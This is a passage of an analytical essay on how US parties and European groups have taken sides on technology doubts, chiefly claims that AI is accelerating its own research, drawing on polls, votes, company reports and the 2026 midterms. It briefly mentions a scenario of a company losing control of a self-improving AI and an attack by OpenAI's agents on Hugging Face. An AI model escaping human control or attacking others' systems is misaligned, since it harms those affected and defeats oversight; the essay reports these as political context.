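The European right has gone in the opposite direction from Kennedy's movement. In 2023 the European Commission proposed separate rules for plants made with new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. Plants with only small changes that conventional breeding could also produce would be exempt from most of the rules for genetically modified crops.

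The Parliament supported the proposal on 7 February 2024 by 307 votes to 263, with 41 abstentions. Most members of the centre-right European People's Party, the liberal Renew group and the European Conservatives and Reformists voted in favour. Most Greens and members of the Left group voted against, and the Socialists and the nationalist Identity and Democracy group were divided. The majority also demanded consumer labels and a ban on patents, which shows that some members were still uneasy about companies controlling seeds. The Parliament confirmed its position that April by 336 votes to 238.

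Negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed on a text in December 2025, but both still had to approve it formally. The text requires labels on seed with the smaller changes but not on food made from the plants, and it allows patents. Plants that tolerate weedkillers cannot qualify for the lighter rules. One of the left's main objections to the older crops therefore does not apply to plants that do qualify, which is partly why a vote on gene editing is a poor guide to how members would vote on Monsanto's maize.

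Left and right divided more clearly in this vote than they had in 2015, when left-wing and right-wing governments were about equally likely to ban the planting of modified crops. Farmers' interests had changed in the meantime, and the main European farm lobby, which is close to the centre-right, wanted crops that could survive drought and disease with fewer chemicals. Italy's right-wing government, which included the League, authorised field trials of gene-edited plants in 2023, although a League minister had once been a leading opponent of modified crops. But Hungary's government opposed the new rules, as did Austria's. The right has no common position across Europe, and a division among members of the Parliament does not show that their voters are divided too.

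### A change of level and a change of owner

The share of people who hold a doubt and the partisan gap in that doubt can change independently. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Democrats favoured new reactors in 2025, about the same as the 51% of Republicans who did in 2016. Democrats were still the less favourable party in 2025 because Republican support had also risen. Doubt about genetically modified food rose between 2016 and 2018, with no clear sign that it had become one party's position.

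Doubts about a technology gain a new political owner only when one party's views shift much more than the other's. This happened with school vaccine requirements, where Republicans' views shifted and Democrats' hardly changed between 2019 and 2025. It has not happened with nuclear power since 2016. Republicans would come to own doubts about reactors only if Democrats overtook them in support for nuclear power, and rising electricity prices or demand cannot cause that if they affect both parties equally.

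The Democrats' reputation for warning about reactors has weakened. A voter in New Jersey or Illinois now hears a Democratic governor promising reactors. The warnings still come mainly from the left, though, and no sizeable group of Republicans has begun to make them. If Democrats stop being associated with these doubts, the most likely outcome is that neither party will be. That wouldn't require Republicans to campaign against reactors, only Democratic leaders to publicly support what they voted for in 2024 over a long period.

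## Who has taken sides on claims that AI is accelerating, 2023–2026

Arguments about AI acceleration, the claim that AI progress is speeding itself up or soon will, often mix three questions: whether AI is speeding up AI research, whether that is dangerous, and whether governments should slow it down. People answer these in many combinations. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, doubts that today's systems are close to human-level intelligence, but in March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful ones. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that his company's systems had begun to improve themselves, and presented this as good news. A political side could own one of these answers and still be divided over the others.

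In the earlier cases, a political side could adopt doubts about safety. With AI acceleration, it may instead adopt belief or disbelief in a factual claim, which outsiders can't easily check because most of the research takes place inside a few companies. People who believe the claim don't necessarily fear acceleration, and an investor may welcome it. Disbelief could also suit either side, since someone on the right can dismiss the claim as a scare story that serves regulators, and someone on the left as a sales pitch by billionaires.

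### The companies spoke first

The mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, but for decades few people besides a small circle of researchers and enthusiasts discussed it. OpenAI brought the idea to a wide audience with *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, less than three months after it released ChatGPT. The company wrote that an AI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

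The open letter that Marcus signed came a month later. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both appeals were much more about danger than about AI speeding up its own development. Scholars on the left, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were among the first to object. They called the open letter hype that distracted from harms AI was already causing, though they still wanted regulation.

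People close to Donald Trump read detailed forecasts of AI acceleration. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that automated researchers could compress a decade of progress into a year. Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company that automates its research and loses control of the resulting AI. Vice President JD Vance said the next month that he had read it. When an interviewer asked whether the United States could pause AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

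Company heads gradually moved from predicting acceleration to reporting it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that AI tools were already helping researchers in "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the current generation of AI might be only one or two years from building the next by itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, described the essay as a warning about imminent risks.

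Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, included figures from inside the company and argued that AI was already accelerating AI development, but that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. It also said that self-improving systems might increase the risk of humans losing control, and that it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. Anthropic expected to slow down too if other leading developers verifiably did so. Scientific American opened its coverage with the possible slowdown rather than the evidence of acceleration, so its readers encountered the factual claim as part of an argument about policy.

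Amodei addressed politicians more directly that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to a wise tree that takes a whole day to say hello.

Several AI insiders issued warnings within three weeks in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later, Amodei urged AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed within hours. Musk's support matters politically because he was also one of the Republicans' largest donors.

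On 28 September Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others published a joint paper saying that the world was not ready for a possible intelligence explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. Executives at rival companies rarely sign the same warning. Academics who had warned about AI since 2023 now had support from insiders who could see the research, though those insiders also had money and reputations at stake.

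### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's strongest figures concern programming. Its model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI. The company thought that estimate was also too high.

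Such estimates deserve caution. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Much better tools have appeared since, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers work now, but it shows that people can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

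Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and had its models suggest a next step for each. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time.

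Even much faster programming may speed up AI research only a little. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that part instantaneous, the project still takes half as long as before. Amdahl's law describes this limit, and Anthropic has already run into it because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Experiments also need computing power, which faster programming does not create.

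Faster progress in the models doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic points out that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven before. AI speeding up research could explain this, but so could the large increase in companies' spending on chips and staff over the same period.

The companies published stronger claims in September. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities.

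Ramez Naam, a technology writer, replied to such claims that month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, where he read the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, holds that large language models are not a viable route to human-level intelligence, and in 2024 he dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." Marcus was still disputing that OpenAI's newest model amounted to artificial general intelligence, a system able to match people at most intellectual work. That question is separate from whether AI is accelerating, since a system could speed up programming without matching people at everything else.

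The evidence that AI makes engineers at these companies faster is fairly good, though most of it comes from the companies. The evidence that AI progress as a whole is now speeding up further progress is much weaker. A well-informed person of either party could reasonably believe or doubt that second claim.

### Republicans

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made the clearest denial by a politician's adviser. In August 2025 he wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that, under those narratives, the leading model should have improved itself and left its rivals far behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. That October, Clark wrote in an essay that AI was already improving parts of the next AI with increasing autonomy. Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", that is, of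 frightening people to obtain rules that would burden its competitors.

Sacks thus gave Republicans reasons to disbelieve the claim and to distrust the people making it. Relations between Anthropic and the administration worsened in 2026. Around the time of Anthropic's June report, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Suspicion of Anthropic also came from outside the right. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the report was "more marketing hype".

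Trump has argued about control of AI rather than whether it is improving itself. On 14 September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned on television that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Neither man denied in these remarks that AI is accelerating, and a person who believed that AI would soon build its own successors might be even more anxious to stay ahead of China.

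Trump has not rejected every precaution. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported that he had earlier favoured "kill switches" for shutting AI systems down. At the end of September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external safety audits.

Other Republicans had been warning about AI for years. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, where Altman and Marcus testified, Josh Hawley of Missouri asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed requiring federal testing of advanced AI systems. Hawley's reasons were partly religious and nationalist. He told a conference of conservatives that month that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," referring to the aim of remaking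 humans through technology.

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, complained on his podcast in 2025 that a nail salon faced more restrictions than "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". That October he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio also signed it, as did Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser, and Glenn Beck, who had campaigned against the flu vaccine in 2009.

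On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified to Hawley's subcommittee that Anthropic and OpenAI planned to reach superintelligence by automating AI research. He put the chance that they would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50% (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). This public warning reached senators through a Republican chairman, which would have been hard to predict from Sacks's posts a year earlier.

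Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, changed his position on AI considerably. In 2025 he promoted a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In September 2026 he discussed catastrophic risks from AI on a daytime television show and said, "This is scary stuff." He hoped to make progress on a bill by Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that would require developers to test their models with government experts. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, which put her at odds with Johnson.

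### Democrats

Democrats had disagreed about AI safety since at least 2024. That year Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote a bill to make developers guard against catastrophic harm. Nancy Pelosi, a fellow Democrat, opposed it, and the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it. Elon Musk supported it a few weeks after endorsing Trump. The bill's opponents were concerned for an important Californian industry, much as Massachusetts politicians had been when biotechnology firms grew up around Boston.

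Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, has gone furthest. In September 2026 he invited senators of both parties to a private briefing with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). By early December he was calling AI development a national emergency and proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence. He told the Senate it was "insane to continue building a rapidly expanding technology" that experts say nobody can control, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

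The party's leaders were less specific. Chuck Schumer, its leader in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing and accused the administration of "looking the other way" despite warnings. Hakeem Jeffries, its leader in the House, promised that AI would be a priority. Representative Ro Khanna of California wanted a new federal agency for AI, like those that oversee nuclear energy and aircraft. These Democrats criticised Trump over the danger, but most of their proposals called for testing and reporting rather than a halt to AI development.

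In November, the Center for American Progress addressed AI self-acceleration directly. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) called automated AI research a potential threat to the world, and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The Center is a liberal think tank that has long supplied Democratic administrations with staff and ideas, so this is a stronger party signal than anything Coxon or Kokotajlo could send, though few voters will have read the paper.

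In May 2026, when the debate was quieter, Saunders found factions for and against AI in both parties. Those factions still existed in December, when WPXI reported that some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. But by then the president and the speaker had clearly opposed slowing it, while the most prominent supporters of a ban caucused with the Democrats.

### The midterm campaigns

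Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly by attacking technology companies. Before the vote, Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid advertising about holding the industry to account, compared with only two Democratic advertisements that mentioned big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and wanted Democrats to keep attacking them, so it had reason to count generously, but even a much lower figure would be a large change.

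The advertisements most often linked the AI industry and its data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Most were not about acceleration, though some candidates did warn of AI's dangers or call for a pause on data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed part of the Democrats' success to opposition to data centres. Voters can oppose a data centre because it may raise their electricity bills without having any opinion about recursive self-improvement.

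AI came closest to appearing on the ballot in local measures on data centres, most of which passed with restrictions. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) warned against reading too much into these results, because 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio and some only changed zoning or approval rules. The point is sound, though Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres.

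The industry's donations helped Democrats link AI with the Republicans. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). After the vote, Edward Markey, who had opposed the nuclear licensing bill of 2024, promised technology executives a very large number of subpoenas.

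Two funding networks tried to prevent the issue from becoming partisan, or at least spent on both sides. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and Brockman helped to finance, favoured light federal regulation. Public First, whose donors included Anthropic and Amodei, favoured stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports these results:

| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
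|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | more than $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races undecided |

The success rates are a poor guide to public opinion because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The networks' most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Bores lost. Wiener, whose Californian bill Newsom had vetoed, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

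In NBC's election-day exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The result does not show whether answers differed by party or which harms voters had in mind.

### What party supporters think about the pace of AI

No published survey seems to have asked Republicans and Democrats whether AI is speeding up its own development. The closest question is whether AI is moving too fast. The table compares four polls from 2026, three by YouGov and one by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll.

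| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI development is moving too fast | 68% | 77% | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 66% | 71% | 5 |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | AI is advancing too quickly | 56% | 68% | 12 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing "too fast" | 54% | 76% | 22 |

The gap appears to have more than doubled, but the polls offered different choices. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), people in the AP-NORC poll could answer "too fast", "about right" or "too slow". Almost everyone chose one of these, and the same was true of YouGov's poll of early May. In YouGov's July poll, about 11% chose none of them. Comparing polls of the same kind is safer. From early May to September, the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving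 too fast fell by 14 points and the share of Democrats by one. From the start of June to July, the Republican share fell by ten points and the Democratic share by three.

Both comparisons suggest that Republicans became more relaxed about the pace of AI while Democrats hardly changed. Neither is conclusive, because one compares polls from two different organisations and the other surveyed so few people from each party that several points of the change could be due to chance. If Republicans had changed their minds by July, Trump's guardrail post and Amodei's call for a slowdown cannot have been the cause, since both came in September.

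Democrats and Republicans already differed before the year's disputes, but by less. In December 2025, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred careful development of AI to rapid development, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favour caution (Balara, 2025). Early in 2026, Fox News found that Democrats were also more likely to think the use of AI was moving too quickly. Among all adults, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 63% in February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 71% in YouGov's early May poll and 64% in September in the AP-NORC poll. Pew let people answer that they were not sure, which probably lowered its figure. The YouGov and AP-NORC polls offered choices similar to each other's, and the seven-point fall between them fits the decline among Republicans.

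The parties are closer together on the danger of AI. Similar shares of Republicans and Democrats told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. They disagreed more about competing with other countries, which mattered more to Republicans, and limiting environmental harm, which mattered more to Democrats. A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had found that optimism and pessimism about AI did not closely follow party. Most respondents wanted the country to slow AI down but not stop it, and also to stay ahead of China.

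Voters did not favour either party to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle it better, 21% the Republicans, and 39% thought neither could do a good job. The belief that AI is moving too fast is now more common among Democrats, but more than half of Republicans share it. It is also a poor measure of belief in acceleration, because people may answer "too fast" out of fear for their jobs or dislike of a data centre, while someone who expects AI to build its own successors within two years may think the pace is about right.

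## Whether early speakers could fix the politics of AI acceleration

In the survey experiment by Macy and colleagues, the first ten people to answer often set the direction for everyone who came after them. Anyone who expects early speakers to do the same for the AI acceleration claim is relying on four premises:

1. Few people have a settled opinion on whether AI is speeding up AI research.
2. Most people cannot check the claim for themselves.
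3. The claim has about as much inherent appeal to Republicans as to Democrats.
4. Party leaders are taking positions on it that voters can see.

If all four are true, people will probably take their view of the claim from their party, and the first clear cues could decide which party believes it. Even then, the cues might determine only which political side people associate with the claim. Many Americans came to think of opposition to genetically modified food as left-wing, although Democratic voters feared the food no more than Republican voters did.

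### How well the premises hold up

Few people are likely to have a settled opinion on acceleration, because AI is still a minor issue for most voters. AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in November 2026, at 1%, according to the Republican polling firm Cygnal (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But people do have opinions about AI in general, and these could influence how they judge claims of acceleration. In a Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Macy's participants had no such fear to draw on when they judged statements about robot lawyers.

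The second premise has the best support, since the companies hold most of the data and even specialists disagree about what the data mean. But people who can't check a claim can rely on their own experience of using AI, layoffs at work or what scientists tell them, instead of their party. Americans couldn't inspect reactors either, yet their support for nuclear power rose and fell with the price of petrol. Some claims about acceleration also come with dates, such as Kokotajlo's forecast that companies might automate all of their AI research by the end of 2028. If people plainly still do much of that work in 2029, members of both parties will find it easier to doubt acceleration, whatever their leaders said in 2026.

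Evidence is mixed on whether claims of AI acceleration inherently appeal more to one political side. In *Both parties agree on AI, just not why*, a collection of polls by the consultancy Penta Group, the partisan gap was 12 points on requiring a safety review before companies release new models and 14 points on worry about losing one's own job. These gaps may already partly reflect party cues, and neither question is about acceleration. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who wins and loses from AI, and found that their beliefs already lined up with their political preferences.

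Older evidence suggests that neither party has a natural position on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, cites a 2019 study by Zhang and Dafoe that found Democrats more supportive of AI development than Republicans. In August 2025, Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* described research by Heonuk Ha that found Democrats in Congress more active and more positive than Republicans in promoting AI. A year later, Democratic voters were more likely than Republican voters to say that AI was moving too fast. Because the questions differ, these findings don't prove that the parties changed places, but they are hard to explain if each party's values have always favoured the same position. If the parties did change places, the first speakers did not cause it. The Trump administration's alliance with the industry is a more likely cause.

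People's belief in acceleration could also depend on what they expect governments to do about it. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four experiments on issues that liberals and conservatives had considered about equally important. Once the researchers paired an issue with a solution that one side favoured, that side rated the problem as more serious and the other side rated it as less serious. Republicans might therefore doubt acceleration when they hear of it alongside a proposal for a pause, and believe it when they hear of it as a reason to outbuild China. The experiments were not about AI, but the vaccine polls fit the pattern. Republican support for school vaccine requirements fell years before Republicans became noticeably more doubtful about the measles vaccine itself.

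The fourth premise is the weakest. Trump and Mike Johnson have argued against regulation without denying that AI is accelerating. The clearest statements for and against the claim came from a liberal think tank and from a presidential adviser, and few voters follow either. Polls also differed on which party voters preferred on AI. In mid-September 2026, the New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

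Voters may get clearer cues from the parties in 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats will introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres from January. Trump can veto whatever passes (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026). Voters would learn from a series of vetoes where each party stands on regulation, and this might influence what they believe about acceleration. In that case the politicians of 2027 would fix the issue's politics, and the company heads and researchers who spoke between 2023 and 2026 would have mattered mainly because they got politicians' attention.

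### Reasons for doubt

Both parties have prominent supporters and opponents of AI. In May 2026, Saunders counted Senator Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and large unions among the Democratic opponents, and the investor Reid Hoffman and Representative Ritchie Torres among the Democratic supporters. Among Republicans, he listed Josh Hawley, Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn as opponents and Marc Andreessen, David Sacks and JD Vance as supporters. Republicans who hear both Hawley and Sacks get no clear cue about which side to take, much as when Bachmann attacked Perry over the HPV vaccine in 2011.

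Opponents in the two parties also want different things. In *Seductive Salience*, the commentator Anton Leicht argues that the coalition that defeated a ban on state AI laws agreed only on what it opposed. Its members ranged from artists in Nashville to listeners of Bannon's podcast.

It is harder to predict which side would believe the AI companies because they spoke first. In the nuclear dispute, the industry mostly denied the danger and outsiders warned of it, whereas AI companies warn of acceleration while selling the product said to be accelerating. A person who distrusts big business could conclude either that AI is dangerous or that the companies are exaggerating to impress investors. Leicht thinks many of AI's mainstream critics find it easier to believe that AI is a scam than that it is powerful. If he is right, the party more hostile to the industry could become the one that doubts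 acceleration. Distrust of private utilities was also a poor guide to where Democrats stood on reactors.

The industry has also tried to keep allies in both parties. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), Leading the Future, a network that favours light regulation, has one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

Job losses could shape the politics of AI acceleration more than anyone's statements about research. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. The risk of human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. Leicht expects that once AI job losses become a prominent issue, people will blame AI for unemployment from any cause. A recession might then lead them to believe in acceleration,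 even if they had heard nothing about automated research.

The effect of an accident would depend on how politicians responded. Chernobyl helped end the party dispute over nuclear power in Austria, while the Covid pandemic started one over vaccines in the United States.

The history of vaccine politics is the best reason to doubt that early campaigners have much influence over which party later adopts their doubts. For two decades the best-known American opponents of vaccines came from the left, but opposition shifted to the right when the parties fought over Covid measures. A fight over a pause, a licensing law or a national ban on data centres could realign the politics of AI in the same way. But Republicans were already less favourable to vaccine mandates in 2014, so the later split was not random. Similarly, respondents in the Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow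 AI down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly likely to want to keep America's lead. If the main dispute is about slowing down, Republicans will probably favour speed, regardless of who campaigned first.

### Can anyone keep the issue from becoming partisan?

Some observers think AI will become partisan whatever early speakers do. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, expects AI to activate existing political divisions, as trade and immigration did. Leicht argues that politicians fit any prominent issue into the message they already have. He thinks AI safety advocates brought Sanders to the subject sooner and influenced his language, but that Sanders's wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, because opposing AI suits its case against corporations.

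*The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* (Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman, 2025) gives this view some support. It reports that the Americans who polarised did so across whole areas of policy, not one issue at a time. If voters come to see AI as another question of business regulation, the sides are already largely settled. But some supporters of each party had not polarised, so even then AI would not divide everyone.

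These arguments are convincing about why American politics tends to split issues by party, but less so about which side each party takes. Republican leaders had long championed free trade when Trump campaigned against it in 2016, and many of their voters followed him. Existing divisions made trade partisan without determining the parties' positions. If a split over acceleration is inevitable and neither party naturally leans strongly one way, early cues from leaders would matter more, because they could decide which side each party takes.

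The parties' voters have not yet taken opposite sides on data centres either, though these were the most prominent AI issue of 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes a survey in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building them in their communities. Majorities in both parties were opposed, although the 24-point gap is wider than the one over building nuclear plants.

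Jacobson and colleagues are more hopeful that politicians and advocates can preserve cooperation. They surveyed state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI policy had broad support in both parties. The researchers attribute this partly to sponsors who relied on academics whom both sides trusted, proposed flexible rules and kept their bills away from subjects on which the parties already had fixed positions. A bill on algorithms could focus on insurance, for example, rather than race or policing. Cooperation declined as lobbying became better coordinated and legislators turned to stronger measures.

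This is good evidence that AI policy can be bipartisan, but weaker evidence that a broad range of voices makes it so. Only 129 of the 7,355 legislators the researchers contacted took part, and the case studies covered only laws that passed, which left out bills that failed because of a party fight. Few voters were paying attention to AI policy in those years, so politicians also had little to gain from fighting over it.

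An unusually broad range of people voiced early concern about superintelligence, including Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, who both signed the same statement in 2025. Even so, the partisan gap over the pace of AI appears to have grown in 2026. But a list of signatures gives the public only a weak cue, and the gap might have been wider without such alliances.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* offers another reason for hope. It reports experiments in several countries that tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects. The messages changed people's policy preferences in the expected directions but made them less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Perhaps uncertainty about AI makes people wary of strong commitments. But the experiments tested messages about the economy, and years of campaigning by a trusted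 party could have a different effect.

Advocates disagree about whether to seek public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends building public pressure around everyday harms such as job losses. Leicht recommends keeping AI safety rules out of public view while industry and its critics agree on precise ones. He admits that this delays the public's say, but argues that elected officials should have a chance to produce something voters can then judge. Congress did something similar in 2016, when its compromise on labelling ended the state contests over genetically modified food before the parties' voters had divided. But farm and food groups were united behind that bill, whereas AI companies and their executives have financed rival campaigns over how strictly to regulate.

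*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* advises the movement to take no position on issues outside its central aims, such as immigration or housing. This would give opponents fewer reasons to call AI safety left-wing or right-wing, but it could not stop them. *Polarization Entrepreneurs* (2026) describes political actors who take part in a policy conflict without aiming to resolve it. A few of them in each party could make AI safety partisan, because preventing that requires restraint from nearly everyone with an audience.

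A broad range of early speakers can therefore probably delay a partisan split and make it milder. They are unlikely to prevent one if a party's leaders think a split would win them votes, as the Swedish and Austrian opposition parties did with nuclear power.

The months after the midterms test how much the parties can still cooperate on AI. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted that compromise would become easier once the parties no longer wanted AI as a campaign issue. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports mixed signs. Ted Cruz hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, but rejected a Democratic senator's proposal for a special AI committee. The same week, three House Democrats announced a caucus on AI safety with no Republican founders.

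### Three courses the dispute could take

One party could come to own belief in acceleration, as the Democrats came to own doubts about nuclear power. The Democrats seem more likely to own this belief too, because their allied think tank has called automated AI research a threat and their voters worry more about the pace of AI. But someone can believe in acceleration and welcome it, whereas people who believed that reactors were unsafe rarely wanted more of them. So Republicans could own the belief if Trump began to argue that AI will soon build its own successors and that America must get there first. McQue reports that Sanders, who hopes to persuade Trump of the opposite, told NPR that Trump "changes his mind every day".

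The AI dispute could instead split each party, as HPV vaccine mandates did in 2007, when Texas Republicans blocked their own governor's order and Democratic governors disagreed with one another. The HPV dispute faded when most of the bills failed. The AI dispute is less likely to fade, because companies will keep releasing new systems and the parties must choose presidential candidates in 2028. Saunders thinks the question for Republicans in 2028 is whether investors who want rapid development can keep populists who distrust the industry in the same coalition. A nominee with a clear position could end a party's division, as Reagan's support for nuclear power helped to do among Republicans.

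The last possibility is that no political side comes to own belief in acceleration for long, just as none came to own the fear of modified food. Regional interests divided Democratic senators over those crops, and most voters paid little attention. Data centres create regional interests in AI too. But AI systems are changing quickly, which will keep giving people new reasons to argue, whereas farmers had planted modified seed for years before the labelling fights and their harvests changed little from year to year. The argument could also end if AI either took over most AI research or clearly failed to, and supporters of both parties accepted the result.

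The table lists observations that would help to tell these courses apart.

| Where to look | One party owns the belief | Both parties are divided | No lasting owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms in 2028 | One warns of or promises self-improving AI, and the other denies it is happening | Both use vague wording after internal fights | Both accept the claim, or neither mentions it |
| Roll-call votes in Congress | Most Republicans and most Democrats oppose each other on bill after bill | Large minorities in both parties repeatedly defy their leaders | Nearly everyone agrees, or votes follow local industries |
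| Surveys on whether AI is speeding up AI research | A gap opens among people who follow politics closely, then spreads to others | Supporters of the same party disagree more as they pay more attention | The gap stays small even among the attentive |

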